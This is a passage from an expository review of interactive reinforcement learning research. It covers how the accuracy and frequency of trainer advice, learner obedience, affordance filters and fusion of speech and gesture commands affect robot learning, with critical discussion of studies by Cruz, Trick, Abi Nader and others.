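A small neural network learned these predictions. Its inputs were a number for the state and a number for the combination of action and object. It had two hidden layers of 46 and 8 units, and its output was either the number of the next state or −1 for an action that would ruin the task. Before each move, the robot removed every action marked −1 and chose among the rest as usual, even when exploring at random.

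With this filter, the robot succeeded in every episode from the start, because an episode could now end only in success. It still had to learn to finish quickly. It took about 100 actions to finish an episode at first, and fewer than 20 within 100 episodes. Its average reward rose from about zero to more than 0.8, close to the 0.86 of a perfect episode.

The 100 episodes also exclude the experience used to train the network. Cruz and colleagues coded the failed states by hand and took examples of the actions that led to them from an earlier run of unaided learning. The network served as a memory of those transitions. A robot in a new kitchen would first have to experience such failures itself, for example by breaking goblets, or get the information from someone.

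### How often to advise

Cruz and colleagues added the trainer to the robot that already had this filter, so their results show the effect of advice when the robot cannot fail. With perfectly correct advice, advising on more than 10 percent of steps helped somewhat, and L = 0.3 clearly reduced the number of actions in the first episodes. More advice helped more at the start. After 50 episodes, though, the robot earned over 0.8 at every level of L and also with no trainer, so the trainer sped up early learning without changing the robot's eventual performance.

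They next held L at 0.5 and varied C from 0.1 to 0.9. When more than half of the advice was correct, the robot learned much as it did with a perfect trainer. When less than half was correct, it learned more slowly than it would have alone, but it still mastered the task eventually.

But the robot's final reward was lower than the unaided robot's at every value of C in this test, even 0.9. This is probably because the trainer took over half of all steps until the end of training, so a robot that already knew the way still had to follow the occasional wrong instruction.

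In a further test the advice faded. To imitate a trainer who gets tired, Cruz and colleagues reduced L by 5 percent after every episode:

next L = 0.95 × current L

At this rate L halves about every 13 or 14 episodes. The total amount of advice is also limited, and if L starts at 0.5, it equals that of ten fully advised episodes. As the advice thinned out, the robot at first needed more actions, because it was now trying poor actions that the trainer had steered it away from. After about 25 episodes, when L had dropped to 28 percent of its starting value, the robot was reducing the number of actions on its own. So it had postponed some of its exploration but didn't depend on the trainer permanently.

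### Which program makes a good trainer

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) tested an obvious choice of trainer, the program that performs the task best, on the 53-state version of the wiping task. They removed the filter, so the robot could fail again. They let 100 robots learn alone for 3,000 episodes each and looked at where each robot had gathered its experience.

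Some robots had specialised in one route, almost always taking either the short one of 15 actions or the long one of 20. Others had explored both routes about equally. Cruz and colleagues picked one robot of each type and called the one that had explored both routes a polymath. They measured how unevenly a robot had spread its experience by the standard deviation of its visits across states, which is large when the robot has visited some states often and others hardly at all.

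| Robot | Average reward per episode | Average visits per state | Standard deviation of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-route specialist | 0.111 | 1,121 | 1,571 |
| Long-route specialist | −0.178 | 1,561 | 1,629 |
| Polymath | −0.004 | 1,308 | 948 |

The short-route specialist earned the most reward but taught worse than the polymath. The robots it trained did only slightly better than robots without a trainer, and after 400 episodes they earned about the same reward. The robots trained by the polymath learned faster and reached a higher reward. They also behaved more alike, which suggests that they got usable advice in more of the states they visited.

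The difference comes from gaps in the specialist's table. The specialist had never visited a whole group of states, so its entries for them were still the random numbers from before training. A beginner often enters such states, and the specialist then recommended whichever action had the highest random number, which is no better than guessing among the seven actions. The setting C doesn't capture this kind of mistake, because even at C = 1 the trainer gives the best advice in its own table, and parts of that table may be untrained.

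The comparison used only one robot of each type, and only the short-route specialist and the polymath served as trainers. It supports the explanation about missing experience better than it supports a general rule for picking trainers by their standard deviation.

Learners can also choose their own trainers. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) gave a learner five trainers, all programs that had learned to reach the same corner of a grid under different reward schemes. The learner consulted the trainer with the highest running total of reward. In 93 percent of cases, it chose the trainer that had received the smallest reward for reaching the goal, which was 5 points, while the largest was 100.

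Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for caution. They suggest that trainers with small penalties per step keep a better total while the learner is still failing. But the learner rarely chose another trainer with an even smaller penalty (0.01 instead of 0.05) and twice the reward for the goal, which doesn't fit that explanation. The trainers also differed in where they had started and how much they had explored, so some may have known the grid better. The result probably reflects the selection rule more than the trainers' teaching ability.

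### How reliable advice must be

Cruz and colleagues used the polymath as a promising trainer and varied all three numbers. They set L to 0.25 and first tried values of C from 0.25 to 1. Perfect advice raised the learner's reward far above what it earned alone, but at C = 0.75 the learner did no better than without a trainer. They then tried values between 0.75 and 1. At C = 0.8 the learner still did about as well as it did alone, while at C = 0.95 it came close to its results with perfect advice.

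When one bad move can end an episode, it matters how often the learner completes a whole attempt without being misled, and this is why C = 0.8 and C = 0.95 have such different effects. Suppose a learner needs 15 steps, receives advice on 25 percent of them, and always follows it. At C = 0.8, a fifth of the advice is wrong, so the learner is misled on 5 percent of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in an episode is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54 percent. At C = 0.95, the learner is misled on 1.25 percent of steps, and the chance falls to 17 percent.

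Without a trainer, the robot explores by choosing a random action on 10 percent of steps. A trainer who takes over a quarter of the steps reduces this to 7.5 percent but adds some wrong instructions. Random and wrong actions together then make up 12.5 percent of steps at C = 0.8 and 8.75 percent at C = 0.95. The less reliable trainer therefore causes more of these actions than it prevents, which could cancel whatever the learner gains from good advice early on.

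More frequent advice didn't help the learner when the trainer was unreliable. Cruz and colleagues raised L to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At C = 1 the learner's reward exceeded 0.5 in every case, but at C = 0.75 it tended to fall slightly as the amount of advice grew.

These results seem to conflict with the 2016 study, in which a robot benefited from a trainer that was wrong almost half of the time. The main difference is how much harm a wrong instruction could do. In 2016, Cruz and colleagues had the trainer give the worst action in its table, but only from the actions that had passed the filter, so wrong advice could send the robot on a detour but never make it fail. A two-step detour reduces the reward by 0.02, whereas breaking the goblet turns a possible 0.86 into about −1, a loss nearly a hundred times as large. The studies also used different amounts of advice and slightly different versions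 of the task, so the filter may not account for the whole difference in results.

Results from a grid task fit the same explanation. Mesto and Cruz moved the goal every ten episodes and let the learner consult a trainer who knew the current goal. A wrong instruction was always the worst action, but in a grid the worst action usually wastes a step or two. They tried 25 combinations of L and C, with 50 runs of each. Learners began to earn positive rewards when both values reached about 0.6. They succeeded 52 percent of the time at that point, compared with 18 percent without a trainer and 85 percent with perfect advice at every step.

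Mesto and Cruz tested values 0.2 apart, so the turning point could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their learners needed more frequent advice than the wiping robot, probably because the goal kept moving and made what they had learned out of date. C still affected the results more than L did.

Evaluative feedback stops helping at a different point. In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) used the Mountain Car task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. Their artificial trainer added 1 to the reward if the car's last action accelerated it in its direction of travel and subtracted 1 if it didn't. They combined six levels of accuracy with six levels of availability, which correspond to C and L, to create 36 trainers, and ran 100 experiments with each.

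The biggest drop in performance came when accuracy fell to 40 percent. If C is the trainer's accuracy, the average comment on a good action is worth C × 1 + (1 − C) × (−1), or 2C − 1. This is 0.2 at C = 0.6 and −0.2 at C = 0.4, so below 0.5 the trainer punishes good actions more often than it rewards them. Above 0.5, more comments help to average out the mistakes, and Bignold and colleagues found that inaccuracy mattered less when feedback was more frequent. Mistakes in action advice don't average out this way in a fragile task, because the learner has already carried out the wrong instruction by the time a correct one arrives.

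### What obedience changes

A learner can ignore some of its trainer's advice. Cruz and colleagues found that when advice was poor, learners that followed only a quarter of it (O = 0.25) did much better than those that followed all of it. When advice was perfect, full obedience was best, but learners with O = 0.25 still earned far more reward than those without a trainer. If the trainer also gives advice on only a quarter of steps (L = 0.25), such a learner follows an instruction on about 6 percent of steps, or roughly one per 15-step episode.

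Low obedience is a crude protection because a learner who ignores instructions at random ignores good and bad ones alike. With L at 0.25 and C at 0.8, lowering O from 1 to 0.25 cuts the wrong instructions the learner follows from 5 percent of steps to 1.25 percent, the same as for a fully obedient learner whose trainer has a C of 0.95. But it also cuts the correct instructions it follows from 20 percent of steps to 5 percent, while the learner with the better trainer would follow almost 24 percent. Arithmetically, low obedience has the same effect as less frequent advice, so a learner with O at 0.25 and constant advice follows instructions as often as an obedient one with L at 0.25.

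To do better, the learner would have to disobey selectively. Cruz and colleagues propose that it should follow advice readily at first, rely more on its own experience later, and return to the trainer in unfamiliar situations, but their learners used a fixed O throughout. The filter in the 2016 study allows limited selectivity, since a robot could also apply it to a trainer's instructions and refuse those it expects to end in failure. Later experiments combined affordances with audio-visual advice.

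### Advice for robots that learn from images

The wiping robot had a list of 53 situations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) instead used a simulated arm that received camera images of its table, each 64 by 64 pixels. The arm had to sort six objects onto two side tables by shape and colour, using four actions: grab, move left, move right and drop. A neural network estimated the value of each action from the image.

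The trainer gave all its advice before normal training, when every robot carried out 1,000 actions to fill a memory with examples. The unaided robots chose all 1,000 at random, while robots with a trainer chose 900 at random and took the last 100 from the trainer. A perfect episode takes 18 actions, so 100 pieces of advice cover five or six episodes, compared with the 300 that followed. After each action in normal training, the program trained the network on 128 examples drawn from this memory, so the robot could learn from an advised action many times.

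Over 300 episodes, robots with an artificial trainer collected 64 percent more reward than robots without a trainer. Moreira and colleagues also had 11 people with little experience of artificial intelligence give the 100 pieces of advice, and the robots they trained collected 59 percent more reward than robots without a trainer. The difference between artificial and human trainers wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally good.

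One of the human trainers gave wrong advice at first. That trainer's robot initially earned less reward than the others, then caught up. Recovery was easy because the advice ended after 100 steps and the memory recorded what each action actually led to, so even a bad instruction produced an accurate record of a mistake.

A program can also store the instructions themselves and reuse them when the trainer is silent. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, compared ways of doing this. The simplest is to repeat an instruction when exactly the same state recurs. This happened 18 times on average in Cart-Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and never with a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers.

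An earlier method sorts states into groups and applies each instruction to a whole group. For the four-legged robot, the standard procedure produced just two groups, so advice for one posture applied to a large share of all postures. Liang and Cruz instead trained a network to summarise the last 16 states so that situations calling for similar actions got similar summaries. The program then found the five most similar stored situations and used their majority instruction, or the average where actions were continuous.

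Learners improved faster early in training with this method, especially the four-legged robot when Liang and Cruz hid part of its state. Some of the gain may have come from training the network on the trainer's own actions beforehand. Later in training, old advice could hold the learner back. Liang and Cruz tested trainers with L at 0.5 and C at 1 or 0.9, and found the method as sensitive to wrong advice as other methods. The network reuses advice from similar past situations without checking whether it was good, so a single mistake can recur many times.

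### Asking for advice when it is needed

In most of these experiments the trainer gave advice at random times. If a trainer's attention is limited, it seems better for the learner to ask for help when it is stuck. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a learner that asked when its performance had clearly worsened or hadn't improved for a set number of steps. It had to wait between requests and could make only a fixed number of them. The task was to pick up a cube with a simulated robot arm, and a program answered the requests.

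| When the learner asked | Final success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| When progress stalled or worsened | 100% | 13.2% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |

The selective learner succeeded as often as the one that asked constantly, using half the feedback. The learner that asked at random did equally well with slightly less feedback than the selective learner, so the experiment gives no evidence that the selective learner chose better moments to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H point out that the task was simple, so help was about equally useful at many points. They expect careful timing to matter more in harder tasks but haven't tested this.

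The same difficulty arose in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026), which used language models as trainers. Learners in a simple grid world could ask models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters for the next action. Before asking, the program predicted what the model might answer and how much better the resulting decision would be. It asked only if a cautious estimate of the benefit exceeded the cost. It then checked separately whether to carry out the answer.

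Learners that asked for advice at every step did worse than learners that never asked, because the models' mistaken advice kept overriding a policy that was improving. The selective learner made 75 to 82 requests over 60 episodes instead of about 3,400. On one of two tasks, its average return was about 0.03 higher than that of a learner without advice. On the other task, it did no better than the learner without advice, though it continued to make requests.

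Shihab and colleagues then gave other learners the same number of requests as the selective learner. The selective learner beat one that asked at random times only on one task with the smaller model, and it never clearly beat one that made all its requests early. Moreira's group also used their 100 pieces of advice early, which does not require working out when a learner is stuck.

Asking for advice may help more where danger is concentrated in a few moments. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car asked an expert program for help when it was in an unfamiliar situation or when the results of its chosen action were very uncertain, as at a junction with a blocked view. It judged its uncertainty against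 recent levels, so the threshold for asking changed as it learned. Each time it asked, it followed the expert for several steps, which let it experience a whole manoeuvre, and then had to wait before asking again. Its success rate was 5 to 7 percent higher than with the same learning method without an expert.

### Errors that have a cause

The artificial trainers in these experiments make each mistake independently of the others, as policy shaping assumes, but a person who misunderstands part of a task will repeat the same mistake.

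Random errors and errors that always fall on the same step can have very different effects, even when the overall error rate is the same. Suppose a learner needs 15 correct steps, follows advice at every step, and fails the attempt if any instruction is wrong. With C at 93 percent in both cases, a trainer who has a 1 in 15 chance of being wrong at each step will get the learner to the end in about 36 percent of attempts, while one who is always wrong at the same step will never get it there.

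Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues came across such a trainer in their experiment for *Interaction is more beneficial in complex reinforcement learning problems*. Simulated arms with one, two or three joints had to reach a target. With probability L, the learner asked whether its last movement had been good, and it undid the movement if the answer was no. The trainer answered yes if the movement hadn't taken the hand farther from the target.

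The arm with two joints learned faster when it asked for feedback on just 10 percent of steps, and the benefit levelled off at about 30 percent. The arm with three joints needed more feedback, and the arm with one joint did not learn any faster with it. Feedback helped most when the learning program's settings were poor, and barely helped when they were good.

The trainer's rule is wrong in some positions. An arm stretched out to one side may have to swing away from the target before it can approach it. In such a position the trainer rejects every useful movement, so a learner that always asked and always obeyed would never reach the target. Stahlhut and colleagues therefore never set L above 0.99, so that the arm could occasionally make the necessary movement without the trainer judging it.

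Shihab and colleagues warn that language models also tend to repeat an error when given the same prompt again, rather than produce independent answers, so asking again is a poor way to check. The short-route specialist's mistakes also followed a pattern, since it gave arbitrary advice in exactly the states it had never encountered.

Some researchers have tried to make artificial trainers more like people. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed building them from records of how human participants gave advice. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) used "realistic" trainers whose average frequency and accuracy of advice came from a human trial. These averages can reproduce how often people are wrong, but not where in a task they make mistakes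 or whether they repeat them.

Bignold and colleagues list other qualities that an artificial trainer could copy. A trainer may know only part of the task, prefer praise to criticism, change its aims along the way, or respond so late that the learner applies the advice to the wrong state. They suggest simple ways to simulate these qualities, such as restricting a trainer to one region of the task or delaying some of its rewards at random. Their experiment varied only accuracy and availability. They recommend using artificial trainers while developing a learning program and testing with people once it is stable.

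## Experiments with recorded speech and gestures

An artificial trainer sends the learner an exact command, but when a person speaks or gestures, a program has to work out which command they meant. If the program gets it wrong, the learner receives bad advice even though the trainer made no mistake. Adding a second channel, such as gestures alongside speech, might correct some of these errors, but the program then needs a rule for resolving conflicts between the two.

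In 2016, Cruz, Parisi and colleagues built such a system for the table-wiping robot and described it in *Multi-modal Integration of Dynamic Audiovisual Patterns for an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario*. The trainer could give each of the robot's seven commands by voice, gesture or both.

### Recognising speech and gestures

For speech, Cruz and colleagues used Google Voice Search, an online recogniser that Google had tuned for web searches rather than for commands to robots. To correct for this, their program took the recogniser's ten best guesses and compared each with a fixed list of command sentences. It compared sounds rather than spelling. The program converted the guesses and the commands into phonemes, the separate sounds of speech, and counted how many phonemes it had to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance. The program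 chose the command with the smallest distance and gave it a confidence value, with a minimum of 0:

confidence = 1 − distance / number of phonemes in the command

Suppose the trainer says "go left" and the recogniser returns "go lift". Only one of the six phonemes in "go left" differs, so the distance is 1 and the confidence value is 0.83. Turning "go lift" into "go right" would take three changes, so the program chooses "go left". The program always chooses the closest command, even if the trainer was talking to someone else, and in that case only a low confidence value would indicate an error.

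A depth sensor filmed the trainer's gestures at 30 frames per second, and software estimated the positions of the head and hands. The program combined every three frames into one to reduce noise, leaving ten measurements a second. Each measurement included the more active hand's movement, angle and distance from the head. Two neural networks, one feeding into the other, matched every three consecutive measurements to gestures they had learned from labelled videos.

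The program then chose the most frequent label among the last five predictions, which together covered 0.7 seconds. The confidence value was that label's share of the five, so if three were "get", the program chose "get" with a confidence value of 0.6. Because the sensor filmed continuously, an eighth label, "still", was used for moments when the trainer wasn't giving a command.

The confidence value for speech measures how similar two strings of sounds are, while the value for gestures measures how consistent the network's predictions are. A network that made the same mistake five times in a row would therefore get a gesture confidence of 1, the maximum. Neither value is the probability that the program has recognised the command correctly, although the next step treats them as comparable.

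### One command from two

When the two labels differ, the program takes the one with the higher confidence value. It then calculates a combined score from the confidence values a (for speech) and v (for vision):

- If the labels agree, score = ln(1 + a + v) / ln 3
- If the labels conflict, score = ln(1 + |a − v|) / ln 3

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by ln 3 rescales the score so that two fully confident labels that agree get 1. If the score is above a threshold, the robot follows the command. Otherwise it ignores the command and chooses its own action. Cruz and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the robot learned best with 0.25.

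Suppose the program recognises "go right" from speech with a confidence of 0.8. If the gesture is also "go right", with a confidence of 0.6, the score is ln 2.4 / ln 3, or 0.80, and the robot goes right. If the gesture is "go left", the score is ln 1.2 / ln 3, or 0.17, and the robot ignores the advice. At this threshold, the robot follows conflicting advice only if the two confidence values differ by more than about 0.32. A threshold of 0.75 would make the robot ignore all conflicting advice, because the score for such advice can't exceed 0.63.

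The agreeing gesture in this example added nothing, since speech alone had a value of 0.8. Agreement can even lower the score, as when values of 0.9 and 0.7 combine to 0.87. If these were probabilities from two independent recognisers, agreement would make the command more certain than either recogniser did alone. The score is therefore useful for deciding whether to obey but can't be read as a probability. Cruz and colleagues designed the formula to raise the score when the labels agree and lower it when they conflict, but didn't derive it from a theory of how recognisers make mistakes.

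### Learning with one channel and with two

Cruz and colleagues recorded a trainer giving each command four times in speech and four times in gestures. They used the recordings to advise 100 simulated learners on 30 percent of steps, over 500 episodes each.

Learners given speech alone or gestures alone needed more than 200 episodes to level off at an average reward of about 0.3. Learners given both reached 0.3 in fewer than 200 episodes and levelled off at about 0.4. A perfect episode earns 0.86 and a failed one about −1. If every success took the short route, these averages correspond to success in roughly 70 and 76 percent of episodes.

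It isn't clear what produced this gain, because the recognisers made almost no mistakes. The speech recogniser got one recording wrong, labelling a "get" as "go home" with a confidence value of 0.5. The gesture recogniser labelled every command correctly, with average confidence values above 0.84. Its only errors were in transitions between gestures, when it sometimes mistook "still" for a command, with confidence values of 0.2 or 0.4.

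Combining the channels would have corrected the error in the spoken "get". With a gesture value of 0.84, the difference is 0.34 and the score is 0.27, just above the threshold, so the robot would have followed the gesture. But that correction can't explain why two channels did better than gestures alone, since the gestures had no such error. The second channel may have helped by suppressing false commands during transitions, or by changing how often advice passed the threshold. Cruz and colleagues didn't distinguish between these possibilities.

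The recordings also avoided most of the difficulties of understanding a live trainer. A program chose when to play each one, so the robot always received a command when it needed one. The trainer never pointed left while saying "right", started a gesture late or changed their mind. Cruz and colleagues note that the system ran offline and that later experiments should include live interaction and more trainers. Their results show that a robot can learn from audio-visual commands, but the experiments hardly test the rule for conflicts.

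### Overriding advice that would ruin the task

Cruz and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the confidence value indicates whether the robot perceived what the trainer meant to tell it, not whether the advice was good. If the trainer clearly says "drop" while the robot is holding the sponge over the right half of the table, the confidence value will be high, but following the command will put the robot in a failed state.

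They therefore let the robot use contextual affordances to check the trainer's commands as well as its own choices. The robot could reject any action that it predicted would lead to a failed state, even if the score was high.

To see how much of this knowledge the robot needed, Cruz and colleagues made the affordance predictions available with a probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Robots that had affordances but no trainer earned about as much reward at 0.3 as robots that had audio-visual advice but no affordances, and more at 0.5 and above. Robots with both did best, but when the predictions were always available, both groups with affordances quickly approached the maximum reward and the trainer made only a slight difference.

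In this task, a robot that used affordances to detect half of the actions that would make it fail learned better than one that received advice on 30 percent of its steps. The comparison favours affordances, though, because Cruz and colleagues trained the prediction network on all 371 state-action combinations, including every one that leads to failure. Affordances help the robot avoid failure, but it can still take more steps than necessary.

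### The cost of poor speech recognition

The group had earlier taught the robot by speech alone. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning through Speech Guidance in a Domestic Scenario*, Cruz, Twiefel and colleagues (2015) reported that learning was robust to wrong instructions caused by recognition errors. The details of the experiment in Cruz's dissertation show how much this robustness depended on affordances.

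Cruz used 33 sentences for the seven commands, so the trainer could say "take the sponge" or "lift the sponge" instead of "get the sponge". Five microphones recorded the same speech, first in their normal positions and then from a metre away. The error rates correspond to these numbers of sentences:

| Microphone | Errors in 33 sentences, normal position | Errors in 33 sentences, 1 metre away |
|---|---|---|
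| Snowflake | 0 | 1 |
| UB1 | 0 | 2 |
| Digital | 1 | 2 |
| Headset | 1 | 4 |
| Pro1 | 9 | 10 |

Cruz then trained robots with the best and the worst microphone, both at a metre. The trainer was a program that knew the task and played recordings of a human voice. Cruz set the probability of feedback, L, to 0.2 and its consistency, C, to 0.9, and calculated how often a correct instruction reached the robot:

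L × C × share of sentences recognised correctly

This gives 17.45 percent of steps for the Snowflake microphone and 12.55 percent for the Pro1. In 100 runs with each microphone, the robots needed fewer actions than robots without a trainer, and the difference between the microphones wasn't significant. Neither group did better than robots with artificial trainers and no speech recogniser, which Cruz attributes to recognition errors.

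This experiment does not show that a poor microphone is harmless, because the robots had full use of contextual affordances and so rejected any misrecognised command that would have ruined the task. The remaining errors could only waste a few steps, and some may have had no effect, since a program that confuses "take the sponge" with "lift the sponge" still has the right command.

Without that protection, the two microphones would probably have produced very different results. In Cruz's printed algorithm, the trainer is silent in the 10 percent of cases that C excludes, so only recognition errors can produce wrong advice. If every sentence error produced a wrong command, the robot would receive one on 5.5 percent of steps with the Pro1 and 0.5 percent with the Snowflake. Assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong command over 15 steps would be 57 percent with the Pro1 and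 8 percent with the Snowflake. In the tests with artificial trainers and no affordances, advice that was correct 75 percent of the time was no better than no advice, and the Pro1's accuracy was about 70 percent.

The errors aren't independent either, since a recogniser that fails on one recording of "drop the sponge" will usually fail on it again. A gesture could help because it doesn't depend on the microphone.

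### Bayesian fusion

The 2016 rule uses only the top label from each recogniser, although most recognisers can also estimate how likely each of the other commands is. Trick, Herbert and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Fusion of Multimodal Advice*, proposed using all of these estimates. For each action, their program multiplies the probabilities from the different recognisers, then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

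P(action | speech, gesture) ∝ P(action | speech) × P(action | gesture)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Policy shaping uses the same multiplication to combine a trainer's labels with a robot's experience. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, if every action is equally likely before the trainer gives advice and the recognisers make their errors independently once the intended action is fixed. Each additional channel adds another factor, whereas the 2016 formula works only for two channels.

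This comparison of the methods treats the earlier values of 0.8 for speech and 0.6 for gesture as true probabilities, with the remainder spread evenly over the other six actions. If both recognisers rank "go right" first, its combined probability is 97 percent, higher than either gave it. If the gesture recogniser ranks "go left" first, "go right" gets 63 percent, "go left" gets 24 percent, and the other five actions share the remaining 13 percent. The 2016 rule would discard this advice, although the advice mostly narrows the choice to two actions.

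The two methods can also favour different actions. Suppose a trainer wants flour, and a flower stands next to it on the shelf. The gesture recogniser assigns 70 percent to "flower", 28 percent to "flour" and the remaining 2 percent to the other five actions. The speech recogniser assigns 36 percent to "flour" and 10 percent to "flower", and splits the rest evenly among the other five.

Under the 2016 rule, "flower" wins by 0.70 to 0.36, with a score of 0.27, so the robot fetches the flower. Multiplying the gesture and speech values gives 0.28 × 0.36 = 0.101 for flour and 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.070 for the flower, which rescale to probabilities of 58 percent and 40 percent. The speech recogniser had low confidence in the command as a whole, but it rated flour 3.6 times as likely as the flower, which outweighs the gesture recogniser's ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favour of the flower.

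Trick and colleagues' robot draws an action at random according to the combined probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, so in this example it would still fetch the flower four times in ten. This causes some avoidable mistakes. But if the recognisers repeatedly give the wrong action the highest probability, the robot also tries others and can discover the right one. Before the draw, the program removes actions that are impossible in the current state.

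The first test of the method used simulated recognisers in a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a fire. Advice was available in the first ten episodes. When both recognisers favoured the correct action, agents learned faster than without advice, and the two fusion methods did not differ significantly. When one recogniser confused left and right, agents with Bayesian fusion learned faster than those using the 2016 rule. When it also confused up and down, only agents with Bayesian fusion learned faster than those without advice.

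In another test, both recognisers were wrong in 20 percent of cases, and Bayesian fusion again did better. A third recogniser improved learning further, although it was correct only 60 percent of the time.

### Ten people and a pancake batter

Trick and colleagues also had ten people teach a robot arm to help make pancake batter by fetching milk and flour and pouring them into a bowl. The arm received a reward of 100 for success and −100 for a failure, such as pouring in the wrong item or reaching for something with its hand full. To provoke recognition errors, the researchers put a flower next to the flour and a roll on the shelf. Speech was ambiguous as well as gestures, because "flower" sounds like "flour" and "roll" sounds like "bowl".

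Each person advised the robot using keywords and arm gestures for 20 episodes with each fusion method, and half of the group started with each method. The robot then continued learning without advice. For every participant, the robot learned faster with Bayesian fusion than without a trainer. Bayesian fusion was better than the 2016 rule for six participants and about equal for the other four.

The split came from differences in the recognisers' output. For the four participants with similar results, one recogniser identified flour accurately and with high certainty while the other had low certainty, so both methods agreed with the first. For one of the others, much as in the example above, the gesture recogniser gave a higher probability to the flower, while the speech recogniser favoured flour with less certainty. The 2016 rule often chose the flower, and Bayesian fusion chose flour more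 often.

This is much better evidence about conflicts than the 2016 recordings, since real people produced the signals and the recognisers often disagreed. However, Trick and colleagues designed the task to cause confusion, so it doesn't indicate how often such conflicts would arise in an ordinary kitchen. They report a significant average advantage over the 2016 rule (p < 0.001). Ten pairs of results could hardly produce so small a value, so the test probably counted each person's 50 repeated learning runs separately. If so, the result is stronger evidence about these ten people's advice than about trainers in general.

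The experiment compared two ways of combining speech and gestures, but it didn't include robots that learned from speech alone or gestures alone. It therefore doesn't show how much the second channel contributed.

Bayesian fusion also depends on the recognisers giving accurate probabilities and making independent errors. If a recogniser is overconfident, multiplication gives its mistakes too much weight, and a probability of zero for the right action rules that action out. If one cause disturbs both channels, the program counts a single error as two pieces of evidence. For instance, a trainer who confuses left and right may name and point to the wrong side, which makes the robot more certain of the wrong command. Trick and colleagues planned to allow for correlations between recognisers in later work.

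### Speech that explains a physical correction

In these experiments, speech and gestures were two ways of giving the same command. Speech can also explain the trainer's actions. If a driver steers an automated car away from a traffic cone, the car also leaves the centre of its lane and may move closer to a puddle. The movement alone doesn't show which of these changes the driver wanted. Saying "Stay away from the cones" makes that clear, but it doesn't specify how far away to stay.

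Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues combined the two in *QuickLAP* (2026). Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning because it infers what the person wants rather than adding advice to trial and error. It also has to reconcile two imperfect signals, and it lets people use their own words instead of a fixed list of commands.

Up to six features describe the car's behaviour, including its speed and its distances from cones, puddles and other vehicles. Each feature has a weight, and the car plans the route with the highest weighted total. When a person corrects the route, the program measures how much each feature changed. A method that used only the physical correction would adjust the weights of all the features that changed, including those the person changed by accident.

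QuickLAP passes the person's words and the measured changes to a language model, which it queries twice. The first query selects the features that the person was talking about. The second produces a suggested change μ for each weight and a confidence value between 0 and 1. The program then updates each weight:

change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ is the change that the physical correction made to the feature. σ² is the uncertainty of the language model's suggestion, which shrinks as the confidence value rises. Λ controls how little the weight can change. It is very large for features that the person wasn't talking about, so their weights barely move.

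*QuickLAP* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the rule with settings under which a confidence value of 0.8 gives the language suggestion 94 percent of the weight and the physical correction 6 percent. At 0.2, the proportions are reversed. Suppose the driver's correction changed the cone feature by 0.5 and the language model suggests raising the feature's weight by 2. The feature's weight then rises by 1.91 at a confidence value of 0.8 and by 0.59 at 0.2, where the result is close to the 0.5 that the physical correction would produce alone.

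### From simulated to human trainers

Abi Nader and colleagues first simulated the person and measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones. When a robot arm had to carry an object around an obstacle, this error was 0.102 with physical corrections alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. They then ran 600 driving simulations on four roads, with six phrases ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone".

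| Road | Error with physical corrections alone | Error with QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, a cone | 0.692 | 0.207 |
| Two lanes, a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.347 |

They report in their abstract that the error fell by over 70 percent. It did on the two simpler roads, but it fell by only 23 percent on the three-lane road and by 56 percent in the robot arm task.

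Specific phrases worked best. Averaged over the roads, the error was 0.17 for "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 for "Be careful", compared with 0.51 without language. Even "Be careful" helped because the language model also received what the correction had changed and could infer what to be careful about. When Abi Nader and colleagues withheld this information, the error rose considerably.

In these simulations, a version that updated the weights from language alone did as well as the full method. The language model still received the effects of the physical correction, but adding the correction to the weight update brought no further gain.

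The two user studies produced different results. In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a real robot arm with a joystick-like device while speaking. The language-only version and the full method, QuickLAP, did about equally well, and both produced lower errors than physical corrections alone. In the main study, 15 non-experts used a steering wheel to teach a simulated car. The error in the car's behaviour was 0.58 with physical corrections, 0.57 with language only and 0.46 with QuickLAP, which was significantly better than either of the others.

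The non-experts often spoke in ways that didn't match the car's features, such as saying "move to the right lane" when the car had no feature for preferring a particular lane. When the language model was less confident about such a request, the rule relied more on how the driver had turned the wheel. The simulated person had never phrased anything this way, so the simulations had made the physical correction look unnecessary.

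Participants also rated QuickLAP as more understandable and more collaborative than learning from physical corrections alone, and they ranked it first on average. They didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

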